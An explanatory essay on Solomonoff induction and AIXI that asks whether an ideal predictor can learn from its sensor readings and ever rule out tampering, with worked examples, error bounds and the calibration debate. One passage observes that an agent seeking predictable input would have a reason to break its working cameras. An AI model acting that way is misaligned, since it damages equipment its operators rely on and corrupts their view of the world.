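# Can Solomonoff induction learn from predicting its own sensors, and can it rule out tampering?

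## What is Solomonoff induction, and what does it count as evidence?

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method for predicting the next item in a sequence of data. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964. The method considers every pattern that a computer program could produce, gives simple patterns more credence at the start, and shifts credence towards the patterns that predict the data well. No real machine can carry it out in full, but philosophers and computer scientists study it as a standard of rational belief, and some AI theorists base their models of an ideal agent on it.

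Yudkowsky (2015), in *Solomonoff induction*, asks what a robot will probably see next, given three years of footage from its webcam. Yudkowsky (2021), in *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, gives figures for such a camera. With 1920 by 1080 pixels, 32 bits of colour per pixel and 60 frames a second, it delivers about 66 million bits per frame and roughly four billion bits a second. Joined in order, these bits form one long string. Each item of input is called a percept, and the robot must assign probabilities to the next one.

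Suppose somebody holds a screen up to the lens and plays a recording of an empty corridor, or gets into the robot's memory and rewrites the old frames. What can the robot learn about the world and its own camera from predicting the string? Can it ever rule out tampering with the string?

### The universal prior

The definition starts with a choice of reference machine, which is in effect a choice of programming language. The machine is a universal computer that can run any program written as a string of 0s and 1s. It is called monotone because it reads its program bit by bit and writes output bits that it can't change later.

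Feed the machine coin flips in place of a program. The universal prior $M(x)$ is the probability that its output begins with the string $x$. Any particular program of length $\ell$ comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U(p)=x*$ means that program $p$, run on the reference machine $U$, prints output that begins with $x$. The sum runs over minimal programs, those that would no longer print $x$ without their last bit. Each extra bit halves a program's contribution, so a 100-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 110-bit one.

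Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, reach the same formula without assuming any preference for simplicity. They give equal probability to every program of some very large length $L$. Shorter programs still get more probability because they can be padded to that length in more ways. A program that needs only $\ell$ bits works with any padding in the other $L-\ell$, so $2^{L-\ell}$ of the $2^L$ candidates are copies of it, and their total probability is $2^{-\ell}$.

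Prediction is then a matter of division. The probability that bit $b$ comes next after $x$ is

$$M(b\mid x)=\frac{M(xb)}{M(x)}$$

Of all the programs that have reproduced the string so far, this is the share, by weight, that goes on to print $b$.

### The same thing as a mixture of hypotheses

Rathmanner and Hutter also give a second form, which looks more like ordinary Bayesian reasoning:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

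Each $\nu$ is a hypothesis, a computable probability distribution over strings (strictly, the sum includes a slightly wider class, described below). $K(\nu)$ is its description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it. The factor $2^{-K(\nu)}$ is the hypothesis's initial weight.

The two forms agree up to a constant factor, even though the first uses only deterministic programs and the second includes random processes. This is possible because uncertainty over deterministic cases gives probabilities, just as a random process does. For example, someone who knows that a cat is behind one of two doors and a dog is behind the other might assign probability 0.6 to the cat being on the left, even though nothing behind the doors is random.

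When a percept arrives, the inductor multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to that percept, then divides by the total so that the weights again sum to one. For example, suppose the robot faces a blinking lamp and receives one bit per frame, 1 for lit and 0 for dark. Under hypothesis A, the lamp strictly alternates, starting lit, and under hypothesis B, each frame is a fair coin toss. If A takes 10 bits to describe and B takes 5 (invented figures), and we ignore every other hypothesis, their initial weights are in the ratio $2^{-10}$ to $2^{-5}$, or 1 to 32. Each bit that fits the alternating pattern doubles A's weight relative to B's, because A assigned that bit probability 1 and B assigned it 1/2.

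| Alternating bits seen | Weight of A | Weight of B | Probability that the next bit alternates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.970 | 0.515 |
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.941 | 0.529 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 0.970 | 0.030 | 0.985 |

After twenty such bits, B's share of the weight is 1 in 32,769. That share never reaches zero, because a coin can always alternate by chance. But two lit frames in a row would eliminate hypothesis A, because it assigned that event probability zero.

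The full mixture includes every computable process from the start, so nobody has to add a new hypothesis when the data turn strange. It includes, for example, a world in which a recording starts playing into the camera lens on the third day. The more bits a world takes to describe, the less prior weight it gets.

### Why the total error is finite

All the guarantees for the method come from one inequality. Let $\mu$ be the true distribution of the percepts, and suppose that it is among the hypotheses. The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as the single term for $\mu$:

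$$\xi(x)\ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$$

This property, called dominance, means that the mixture's probability for a string never falls below a fixed fraction of the string's true probability, however long the string grows. The convergence proof in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* uses the same inequality for $M$.

Take first a world with no randomness, where $\mu$ puts all its probability on one infinite string. For any probability $p$, the shortfall $1-p$ is at most $-\ln p$. Adding up the shortfalls over all time steps, as *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* does, gives

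$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\bigl(1-M(x_t\mid x_{<t})\bigr)\le-\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\ln M(x_t\mid x_{<t})=-\ln M(x_{1:\infty})\le K(\mu)\ln 2$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the string before step $t$. The logarithms of the step-by-step predictions add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole string, and dominance puts a floor under that probability. Suppose the inductor always bets on the likelier bit. Each wrong bet means that it gave the actual bit at most 1/2, which uses up at least 1/2 of the budget. The number of wrong bets is therefore at most $2\ln 2$, or about 1.4, times the length of a program that generates the string, the figure that *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also gives. If 1,000 bits suffice to generate everything that the camera will ever deliver, the robot makes fewer than 1,400 mistakes in an infinite lifetime.

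For worlds with randomness the result, which Rathmanner and Hutter credit to a 1978 paper by Solomonoff, is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}_\mu\sum_{b}\bigl(M(b\mid x_{<t})-\mu(b\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\le K(\mu)\ln 2+O(1)$$

The left side adds up, over all time, the expected squared gap between the inductor's probabilities and the true ones. The $O(1)$ is a constant that does not depend on $\mu$. Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* proves the bound for mixtures in general. The proof first shows that the squared gap at each step is at most the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Relative entropy is the average, under the true distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the inductor's. Summed over the first $n$ steps, these relative entropies equal the expected value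 of $\ln\bigl(\mu(x_{1:n})/\xi(x_{1:n})\bigr)$. By dominance, the ratio is at most $2^{K(\mu)}$, so its logarithm is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$. This limit does not depend on $n$, so it also holds for the infinite sum. A sum of infinitely many non-negative terms can be finite only if the terms shrink to zero, so the inductor's probabilities converge to the true ones.

In a noisy world, even a predictor that knows $\mu$ makes errors. Hutter shows that if it makes $E$ errors, the mixture makes at most $2H+2\sqrt{EH}$ more, where $H$ is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$. If $K(\mu)$ is 1,000 bits and $E$ is one million, the mixture makes at most about 54,000 extra errors.

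The bound limits the total prediction error but not when the errors occur, so a robot whose feed has been dull for a year may still make most of the errors the bound allows. Rathmanner and Hutter discuss the odd result that, after $n$ ones in a row, the probability of a zero is on the order of $2^{-K(n)}$, which depends on how simple the number $n$ is. The inductor gives a slightly higher probability to a zero after exactly 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, though both probabilities are minute.

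A companion result makes no assumption about where the string comes from. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) scores each prediction by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. On any string, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any predictor in the mixture by at most the negative logarithm of that predictor's initial weight, which is $K$ bits with the weights used here and base-2 logarithms. Yudkowsky's dialogue applies this idea to a baby, treating its innate wiring as a 75-megabyte program. Each time the inductor gives the next pixel half the probability that the baby gives it, the inductor permanently uses up one bit of those 75 megabytes. The camera described above delivers more than 75 megabytes in one second.

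Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff induction vindicates Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simple explanations, though its advocates often present it that way. The proofs need only dominance, which any positive weights guarantee. He seems right about convergence, but simplicity still determines the size of the constant, and so which worlds the inductor learns quickly.

### Leaks, incomputability and the assumption behind the bound

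Some programs print $x$ and then run forever without printing another bit. They count towards $M(x)$ but towards neither $M(x0)$ nor $M(x1)$, so the probabilities for the next bit can sum to less than one, say 0.6 and 0.3 with 0.1 missing. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) defines a semimeasure as a function that allows such a shortfall, so that the probability of $x$ may exceed the sum for its two continuations. The mixture's wider class of hypotheses consists of the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below. Nobody can filter out the ones with missing probability beforehand, because no procedure can decide in general which programs will stop printing. Solomonoff normalised the probabilities by dividing each by their sum, so 0.6 and 0.3 become 2/3 and 1/3. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two interpretations of the missing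 probability, as the chance that the sequence ends or as a defect in the predictor. Sterkenburg doubts the first, because one could encode the end of the sequence as a percept like any other.

The method is also incomputable. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, one can build a string by computing the predictor's probabilities at each step and appending a bit to which it gave 1/2 or less. This string is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2. So no computable predictor converges on every computable string, whereas $M$ does. One can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running more programs for longer, but one never knows how close the approximation is. The predictions $M(b\mid x)$ are ratios, so a new estimate of them may even be worse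 than the last.

The convergence guarantee assumes that the true distribution $\mu$ is among the hypotheses, a condition called realizability. Hutter considers this assumption very weak because he holds that all valid physical theories are computable. Sterkenburg answers that it is still an assumption about nature, and one that is hard to evaluate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds that $M$ also converges on some incomputable distributions, so realizability is sufficient for convergence but not always necessary.

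### Adding actions and rewards

The robot described so far only watches, but AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, also acts. At each step it outputs an action and receives a percept, which includes a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are programs that take its actions as input and output percepts, and shorter programs again get more weight. AIXI calculates the expected total reward for each course of action, averaged over all these programs by weight, and takes the first action of the best course. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says the model assumes a computable environment, the universal prior, and either a time horizon or a rule for discounting later rewards. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI, unlike the mixture of programs it uses, cannot even be approximated from below. The model is dualistic because the agent is separate from its environment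 and interacts with it only through actions and percepts.

### The percepts are the whole of the evidence

The string $x$ is the only input from the world to the prediction formula. The formula gets no separate information about what the bits mean, which sensor produced them or what condition that sensor is in. A hypothesis may describe a galaxy, a planet and a robot with a cracked lens, but the update uses only the probabilities that the hypothesis assigns to strings of percepts.

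Yudkowsky's dialogue is strict about what counts as evidence. One speaker proposes finding the probability that Canada will invade the United States by giving the predictor everything a person has ever sensed, starting with the darkness of the womb, as raw nerve signals rather than a tidy series of invasions and non-invasions. The other speaker questions this because alcohol acts on neurons directly, and its effect is not sensory information in any simple sense. She does not press the point, but it is central to the robot's difficulty. Alcohol changes the predictor itself, and this shows up in the evidence only if later percepts differ because of it.

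The robot's makers might add a second camera, or a switch that trips when somebody opens the casing. The inductor would add their readings to its string and treat them like any other percepts. On one hypothesis, the switch reads "closed" because the casing is closed. On another, it reads "closed" because somebody has wired it to. The inductor compares these hypotheses like any others, by the probability each assigned to the bits that arrived. If both assigned the same probability, the ratio of their weights stays the same.

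## Can it learn from how well its own sensor readings are predicted?

Solomonoff induction learns from how well its sensor reports are predicted in the sense that its update consists entirely of giving more weight to hypotheses that predict them well. But the inductor's own success at predicting the reports is not further evidence that the sensors work. That success adds nothing to the evidence in the reports themselves, and accurate prediction is a poor sign that sensors work in any case.

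### Faults that leave a pattern

With base-2 logarithms, the weight of a hypothesis $\nu$ after the string $x$ is proportional to

$$2^{-(K(\nu)+L_\nu(x))}$$

where $L_\nu(x)=-\log_2\nu(x)$ is the hypothesis's total log loss on the string. A hypothesis can therefore make up for a longer description by predicting better, one bit of length for one bit of loss.

In an example with invented figures, a sensor reports every minute whether a door is open, and the sensor sometimes sticks in a regular way. One hypothesis describes the door and an intact sensor in 100 bits. It treats the odd readings as noise and gives each actual reading a probability of 0.9. Another hypothesis adds the sticking fault, takes 115 bits, and gives each actual reading a probability of 0.99. The intact-sensor hypothesis is 15 bits shorter, so it starts with 32,768 times the weight. But each reading multiplies the relative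 weight of the faulty-sensor hypothesis by 0.99/0.9, or 1.1, a gain of about 0.1375 bits. The faulty-sensor hypothesis overtakes after 110 readings, and after 200 it has about 5,800 times the weight.

A subtler fault takes longer to learn. If knowing about it raised the probability of each reading only from 0.9 to 0.901, recovering the same 15 bits would take about 9,400 readings.

A long record of working correctly gives a sensor surprisingly little protection against this. Suppose the sensor works for a million readings and then starts to stick. A late-fault hypothesis has to specify when the fault began, which takes about 20 bits for one reading in a million. Both hypotheses predicted the earlier readings equally well, so those readings don't favour the intact-sensor hypothesis. The late-fault hypothesis therefore has to make up 35 bits instead of 15, which takes 255 sticky readings.

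This calculation does not identify the 115-bit program as a claim about a sensor. The program's extra bits describe a regularity in the readings, which a person reading the program may recognise as a sensor fault. Another program could model the same regularity as coming from the door's hinges and predict the readings equally well.

### The inductor's own track record

Now suppose the inductor keeps a record of the probability it gave to each percept before the percept arrived. Could it learn anything more from this record? The universal prior is a fixed function, so the string determines every prediction that the inductor made along the way. Write $S(x)$ for the whole record. Given $x$, every hypothesis agrees about what $S(x)$ is, and so

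$$P(\nu\mid x,S(x))=P(\nu\mid x)$$

In the earlier blinking lamp example, the two hypotheses were strict alternation and a fair coin, and the data were ten alternating bits. The mixture gave those ten bits a joint probability of 1/32, so its total log loss was exactly 5 bits, about 4 of which came from the first five flashes. Since this loss can be calculated from the ten bits and the two initial weights, adding "my loss was 5 bits" to the evidence leaves the weights of both hypotheses unchanged.

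The statistician Dawid reached the same conclusion about weather forecasters in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days to which he gave a 30% chance of rain. Suppose it has rained on only 20% of those days. Several statisticians had suggested that he should then say 20% whenever he feels inclined to say 30%. Dawid objects that a forecaster who sees each day's weather before making the next forecast already knew his record when he arrived at 30%. If he now says 20%, he gives one event two probabilities on the same information, which a coherent forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, can't do.

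This argument assumes that the forecaster has worked out everything that follows from his prior. A real program that only approximates Solomonoff induction hasn't, and a poor prediction record may show its makers that the approximation is bad.

Predictive success would be a poor guide to the state of the sensors even if it did count as extra evidence, because calibration and log loss measure only how well predictions match the sensors' reports, which may not match the world. If a camera freezes and sends the same frame for ever, a short program that repeats one stored frame generates the whole feed, so the robot's predictions soon become almost perfect. The same happens if somebody replays one hour of footage in an endless loop. A live view of a busy street would stay harder to predict. If the robot ranked its cameras by how well it predicted them, the frozen one would therefore come out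 near the top, and an agent that sought predictable input would have a reason to break the others.

The robot can still discover the freeze from the frames themselves. Sensor noise makes two successive frames from a working camera differ slightly. If a working camera would repeat a frame exactly only one time in a million, ten exact repeats give the frozen-camera hypothesis an advantage of about 199 bits. A recording that keeps its original noise and is played only once might leave no such trace.

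### A sensor that always shows the less likely bit

A Solomonoff inductor cannot learn to predict some sensors. Suppose a saboteur rigs a one-bit sensor so that it always shows the bit to which the inductor assigns the lower probability. A robot that always predicts the more likely bit is then wrong every time. If any program generated these readings, the robot would make only finitely many mistakes. So no program generates them, and the true process is not among the inductor's hypotheses.

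The same trick appears in Putnam's 1963 argument against computable predictors, which was aimed at the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) describes Carnap's project as a search for a rule that would calculate, from the data alone, how strongly the data support a prediction. Putnam asked that such a rule be computable and also eventually detect every computable pattern, and his argument shows that no rule can do both.

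Solomonoff induction escapes the argument only because it is incomputable. The saboteur would have to compute something no computer can to defeat the ideal inductor at every step, but he could defeat a real program that approximates it with just a copy of the program and a computer fast enough to run it. Adding incomputable hypotheses to the mixture doesn't end the problem. An inductor with access to a device that solves the halting problem (determining whether a given program ever stops) could cover more sequences, but a saboteur with the same device could defeat it in the same way.

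The ideal inductor gives each bit that appears on the rigged sensor a probability of at most 1/2, so it loses at least one bit of log loss per step. The hypothesis that the sensor is a fair coin loses exactly one bit per step, and the inductor's total loss can exceed that hypothesis's by no more than a constant. The excess over one bit per step therefore has a finite sum and must shrink to zero, which means that the inductor's probabilities approach 1/2 for each bit. The guarantee about log loss still holds, but the inductor leans very slightly towards the wrong bit every time, so its guesses are always wrong, while random guesses would be right about half the time.

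It seems odd that the hypotheses leave out a pattern that can be stated in one sentence. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* raises a general form of this objection. For any probability distribution, there is a smallest number whose probability falls below some tiny threshold. That is a short description of the number, so a good formal version of Occam's razor ought to give the number more probability than that threshold. One commenter replied that the phrase doesn't count as a description for Solomonoff induction, because nobody can use it to compute the number. The post's author answered that this is the problem, since some uncomputable physics might allow a device that finds the number. The rigged sensor would be such a device, so how worrying it is depends on how seriously one takes uncomputable physics.

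Convergence can also fail without a saboteur. The guarantee for random processes holds with probability one, so it allows exceptional sequences. Marcus Hutter and Andrej Muchnik found that the inductor can fail to converge on certain sequences that pass every computable test for random coin tosses. *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends this result from fair coins to a wider family of computable distributions. A process that follows one of these distributions produces such a sequence with probability zero.

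### May a Bayesian doubt its own reliability?

Statisticians and philosophers have argued over a related point since Dawid's paper. Its main theorem is that a coherent forecaster assigns probability one to turning out to be well calibrated. This is because, under his own probabilities, the gap between each outcome and his forecast has an expected value of zero, whatever has happened so far, and the average of these gaps over infinitely many days goes to zero with probability one. The result holds for any infinite set of days he picks, provided he decides whether to include each day before he sees its weather.

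Dawid himself found this hard to accept. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature he thinks the next day has a 50% chance of exceeding, and 80% of days turn out warmer. He must attribute the whole run to chance and keep giving each new day a 50% chance of being warmer than the temperature he names. Dawid calls it a paradox that a theory of rationality demands such certainty when no realistic forecaster has it.

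He had left open whether some prior might be calibrated on every possible sequence. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none is. For any prior, one can describe a world where the real chance of rain always differs from the forecast. It might be 20%, for example, whenever the forecaster says 80%.

In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), Belot argues that failures like these are the normal case, and proves it with a game. Two players build an infinite record of snowy and snowless days by taking turns to add any finite number of days. On each of her turns, the second player adds snow when the forecast chance of snow is below one half, and no snow otherwise. She keeps going until the average error is at least a quarter, either on the days with low forecasts or on those with high ones. Whatever the first player does, the forecaster ends up badly calibrated.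 In topology, a set of sequences counts as negligibly small if the second player in such a game can always keep the result out of it, so the sequences on which the forecaster succeeds form a negligibly small set. The second player does what the rigged sensor does, but only in bursts, each long enough to outweigh the days before it.

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), extends the charge to questions about a whole sequence, such as whether it is periodic. For the robot, this means asking whether its camera is playing a recording in an endless loop. No finite amount of footage can settle the question, because a loop may break off tomorrow and any footage may turn out to be the first round of a very long loop. An open-minded robot is one for which, whatever it has seen so far, some further footage would bring its credence in a loop to at least one half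 and other footage would bring it below. An adversary can show such a robot a loop until it thinks a loop likely, break the loop until it doesn't, and repeat this forever. Belot proves that, in the topological sense, most sequences keep an open-minded agent wavering like this. He concludes that Bayesianism makes a kind of arrogance compulsory, because every prior nevertheless gives probability zero to the set of sequences on which it fails.

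Belot considers two ways a Bayesian might avoid the problem. The first is to dismiss the troublesome sequences as sceptical fantasies. Belot replies that they differ from sceptical fantasies because the agent will eventually see every bit, and the evidence refutes every false hypothesis about the sequence in the end. The second is to forbid open-minded priors. Belot responds with the example of a second-by-second record of which of two points on the surface of Hyperion, a moon of Saturn, is nearer to the planet. He asks why, if the motion may be either chaotic or periodic with a very complicated period, rationality should require some finite stretch of data to settle the matter for good.

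The philosopher Huttegger replied in 2015 that, for claims about observations, expecting to converge to the truth is a minimal requirement for learning from experience, and so is not immodest. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018), criticize the topological standard itself. Following it would require extreme opinions, before seeing any data, about things like the long-run behaviour of observed frequencies. They propose that modesty should mean responding to new evidence, so that rival investigators can use shared facts to settle their disputes.

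*Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) mentions another way to avoid the problem, which is to change the mathematics. Convergence is no longer guaranteed for agents who use imprecise probabilities (ranges of values instead of single numbers), or for agents who reject countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive possibilities sum to the probability that one of them is true. Such agents can admit that they might fail to converge. But Solomonoff induction uses precise weights and sums over infinitely many hypotheses, so either change would make it a different method.

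For Solomonoff induction, the dispute seems to depend on realizability, meaning whether the mixture includes the process that generates the data. The mixture gives its own failures probability zero, and by dominance every computable distribution in it must also give them probability zero. So no computable sequence is among the failures, and the robot could waver forever about the loop only if its footage were incomputable, or if a computable random process produced an outcome to which that process gave probability zero. Anyone who accepts that the world is computable has already accepted what Belot calls arrogance. Doubt about whether the world is computable is a reason to distrust the inductor, but the inductor can't represent that reason.

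This forced confidence applies only to the percepts, not to their causes. Belot gives the example of a coin that lands one way two-thirds of the time and may be a nickel, a dime or a quarter. A Bayesian who hears only the results of the tosses expects to learn which way the coin is biased, but has no reason to expect to learn its denomination. Similarly, the robot can be sure that it will learn to predict its camera's readings and still doubt that the camera shows what is in the corridor.

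### What goes into the string

Somebody has to decide what counts as a percept, and the choice affects which faults the inductor can find. Machinelearning's *Abstracting sensory data in Solomonoff induction*, a wiki page that draws on Yudkowsky's dialogue, gives more examples like the one about Canada invading the United States. The data for predicting tomorrow's sunrise should include how bright the sun was and how every physics experiment came out, as well as a 1 for each past sunrise. An inductor that predicts the colour of the next ball from a barrel should also know that there is a barrel, and what came out of earlier barrels.

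In the page's third example, a device prints 1, 2, 3, 4, waits an hour, and then prints 5. A simple counting program perfectly fits a string that contains only the numbers, but it fails if the string also contains a blank for every moment without output.

Tidying can hide a broken sensor in the same way. If a motion detector's log records only changes, a quiet room and a dead detector both produce an empty log, however long the inductor waits. Suppose the string also contains the detector's voltage every second, and the last binary digit of each reading varies like a coin toss when the detector works but stays constant when it is dead. Each constant reading then favours the dead-detector hypothesis by one bit. If that hypothesis takes 15 more bits to describe, the two hypotheses become equally probable after 15 seconds. Similarly, if half the cameras of some make have failed within a year,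 the inductor can use this background knowledge only if the failures appear somewhere in its string.

Someone who records "the sun rose" as data has already decided that the camera was working and pointing at the sky. With a raw feed, the inductor has to decide this itself, and it can handle the extra bits because it has unlimited computing power. A real machine has to discard most of its input, and its designers may make it discard evidence of a fault along with the noise.

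Even a raw feed has to begin at some point between the world and the inductor. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asks how the method could apply to people, whose perceptions are experiences and not strings of symbols. Sterkenburg suggests that one can perhaps encode any learning problem as a binary sequence, but the theory doesn't specify which encoding to use. For a robot, the string might begin at the chip that turns the camera's voltages into numbers. The inductor would then learn about a loose wire leading into that chip only through the numbers the chip produces.

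## Why does the possibility of tampering keep some weight?

A hypothesis loses weight to a rival only when the rival predicts the percepts better. Many tampering hypotheses predict exactly what a working sensor would deliver, either forever or until some future date, so normal readings cannot count against them.

### Uneventful readings leave the odds alone

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, writes $w_\nu$ for the initial weight of a hypothesis $\nu$ and $w_\nu(x)$ for its weight after the string $x$. Updating divides every weight by the same total, which cancels in the odds between two hypotheses $\nu$ and $\mu$:

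$$\frac{w_\nu(x)}{w_\mu(x)}=\frac{w_\nu}{w_\mu}\cdot\frac{\nu(x)}{\mu(x)}$$

If both hypotheses gave $x$ the same probability, the last fraction is 1, so the odds between them remain at their starting value, however long $x$ is.

Suppose that "the camera works normally" takes 1,000 bits to describe, and that "the camera works normally until reading $T$, and then replays its first hour" takes 40 more. The odds of the second hypothesis against the first are $2^{-40}$, or about $9\times10^{-13}$. Both hypotheses give the same probability to every reading before $T$, so the odds are still $2^{-40}$ after a million uneventful readings, if $T$ has not yet arrived.

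The absolute weights do change. The two hypotheses start with weights of $2^{-1000}$ and $2^{-1040}$ because they share the total with a vast number of others. As the readings rule out those others, both weights rise by the same factor. If "normal" ends up with nearly all the weight, the tampering hypothesis ends up with nearly $2^{-40}$, so the uneventful readings have made tampering at $T$ far more probable than at the start.

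*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that each weight is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, under the inductor's own probabilities, equals its present value. So the inductor can't expect the next reading to lower its credence in tampering on average. A quiet reading lowers the weight of a tampering hypothesis only to the extent that a disturbed reading would have raised it. If the hypothesis predicts a quiet reading as confidently as "normal" does, that reading is no evidence about which of them is true.

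### Four kinds of tampering hypothesis

How much a quiet record does against tampering therefore depends on when the tampering would show.

Visible tampering would already have changed the sensor readings, so the readings confirm or refute it, as with the frozen camera. For example, a single new shadow in the footage rules out the hypothesis that someone has been replaying the same hour since yesterday.

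**The hypothesis that tampering will start at a future reading $T$** keeps its odds against the no-tampering hypothesis until then. At $T$, the camera either starts to replay its first hour or it doesn't, and within a few frames one of the two hypotheses has failed. But the mixture also contains tampering hypotheses for $T+1$, $T+2$ and every later reading, and the failure of one doesn't change the odds of the others.

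A hypothesis of **tampering at a constant rate** does lose weight steadily. Suppose that at each reading there is a chance $h$ that somebody opens the robot's casing for the first time and trips the switch. This hypothesis gives $t$ readings without a trip probability $(1-h)^t$, while the hypothesis that nobody ever opens the casing gives them probability 1. With $h=0.001$, ten thousand such readings reduce the odds of the first hypothesis against the second to $4.5\times10^{-5}$ of their starting value.

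If the hypothesis leaves $h$ open and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, one averages over them:

$$\int_0^1(1-h)^t\,dh=\frac{1}{t+1}$$

After 1,000 quiet readings, the odds of tampering are 1/1,001 of what they were. In the long run, the odds fall more slowly than they would for any fixed rate, because the quiet readings eliminate the high rates first and leave the low ones.

**Observationally equivalent tampering** never changes the probability of any reading. For example, somebody might intercept the camera's signal and pass on every bit unaltered, or replace the corridor with a simulation that is perfect in every frame. Readings can't distinguish such tampering from "normal", so the odds between the two never change. If Solomonoff induction sums over programs, the tampering hypothesis is a separate program with its own weight, but if it sums over probability distributions,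 the hypothesis has no separate entry because it gives the same distribution over percepts as "normal".

The table shows what fraction of its starting odds each hypothesis keeps, measured against a hypothesis that predicted every quiet reading with certainty.

| Tampering hypothesis | After 1,000 quiet readings | After 10,000 quiet readings |
|---|---|---|
| The readings have been coin tosses from the start | $2^{-1000}$ | $2^{-10000}$ |
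| Tampering begins at reading 1,873,204 | 1 | 1 |
| Tampering begins with chance 0.001 at each reading | 0.37 | $4.5\times10^{-5}$ |
| Tampering begins at an unknown constant rate | 1/1,001 | 1/10,001 |
| Tampering never changes a reading | 1 | 1 |

Even among constant rates, some hypotheses keep most of their weight for a long time. The rate $h=10^{-12}$ is simple to describe, so it starts with a fair weight, and a million quiet readings reduce that weight by only about a millionth.

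The rate $h=0$ is simpler still. If the switch will never trip, the inductor can become nearly certain of that, because the universal prior gives every computable rate some positive weight, and the most weight to simple values such as 0 and 1. A statistician who spreads belief evenly over all rates gives any single rate, including exactly zero, probability zero, so no number of quiet readings can convince her that the switch will never trip. Rathmanner and Hutter discuss this as the confirmation problem in Laplace's treatment of balls drawn from an urn.

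### The weight of all future dates together

How close Solomonoff induction gets to certainty, and how soon, depends on $D(t)$, the combined weight of every hypothesis that fits the first $t$ readings and departs from the true law later.

When the true law is deterministic, $D(t)$ tends to zero. Each program that departs does so at some finite step, and the readings eliminate it at that step. The initial weights of all these programs have a finite sum, so the total weight of those not yet eliminated must shrink to zero. For random laws, the same conclusion follows from David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's 1962 theorem on how the opinions of Bayesians merge as evidence accumulates.

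But $D(t)$ shrinks extraordinarily slowly, because some very large numbers have very short descriptions. A program can print a tower of a hundred tens, each the exponent of the one below, with little more than a loop that runs a hundred times. Suppose that "normal until the step with that number, then altered" takes 60 bits more to describe than "normal". Its odds relative to "normal" are then $2^{-60}$, or about $9\times10^{-19}$, and they remain at that value for longer than any physical camera could last.

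Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, make this exact. Let $m(t)$ be the length of the shortest description of any number that is at least $t$:

$$m(t)=\min_{n\ge t}K(n)$$

To build a hypothesis that departs after step $t$, take the program for the true law, add a description of the most easily described number $n\ge t$, and add an instruction to depart after step $n$. This costs $m(t)$ bits plus a constant, so

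$$D(t)\ge c\,2^{-m(t)}$$

for some $c>0$ that does not depend on $t$.

The function $m$ grows without limit, but more slowly than any computable function that does so. Take any computable function $f$ that creeps upwards without limit, however slowly, and let $t_k$ be the first step at which it reaches $k$. Given $k$, we can find $t_k$ by computing $f(1)$, $f(2)$ and so on, so $t_k$ has a description of about $2\log_2 k$ bits plus a constant. Just before step $t_k$, $m$ is at most about $2\log_2 k$, because $t_k$ still lies ahead. By then $f$ has nearly reached $k$, which is far larger than $2\log_2 k$ when $k$ is large. Therefore $D(t)$ tends to zero more slowly than any computable function that falls steadily to zero, and even $1/\log\log\log t$ eventually drops below it.

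### "Some day" and "next"

The error bound proved earlier for deterministic laws still holds, even though tampering keeps some weight. The probabilities that the inductor wrongly gives to a departure from the true law at the next step, added over all time, come to at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$, which is about 693 if the true law takes 1,000 bits. Over the first billion readings, the robot therefore gives a departure at the next reading an average probability of less than one in a million. Even if it runs forever, it can give a departure a probability of 1% or more at no more than about 69,300 readings.

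The two results are compatible because a hypothesis dated to reading 5,000,000 counts towards "tampering some day" at every reading before that date, but it counts towards "tampering next" only once. The case of the unknown constant rate shows the difference in numbers. After $t$ quiet readings, the odds of that hypothesis are $1/(t+1)$ of their starting value, and on that hypothesis the chance that the switch trips next is $1/(t+2)$. After 1,000 readings, "some day" therefore keeps 1/1,001 of the starting odds, while "next" has only about one millionth. Since

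$$\frac{1}{(t+1)(t+2)}=\frac{1}{t+1}-\frac{1}{t+2}$$

the values for "next" add up to exactly 1 over all time, whereas the values for "some day" have an infinite sum.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* applies the slowly shrinking lower bound $2^{-m(t)}$ to the next percept at every step. This cannot be right, because $2^{-m(t)}$ eventually stays above $1/t$, so its sum over all steps is infinite. The 2015 paper correctly applies the bound to the probability that a counterexample appears at any later time. For the next percept, Rathmanner and Hutter note that the error probability is below $1/t$ at all but a vanishing fraction of steps.

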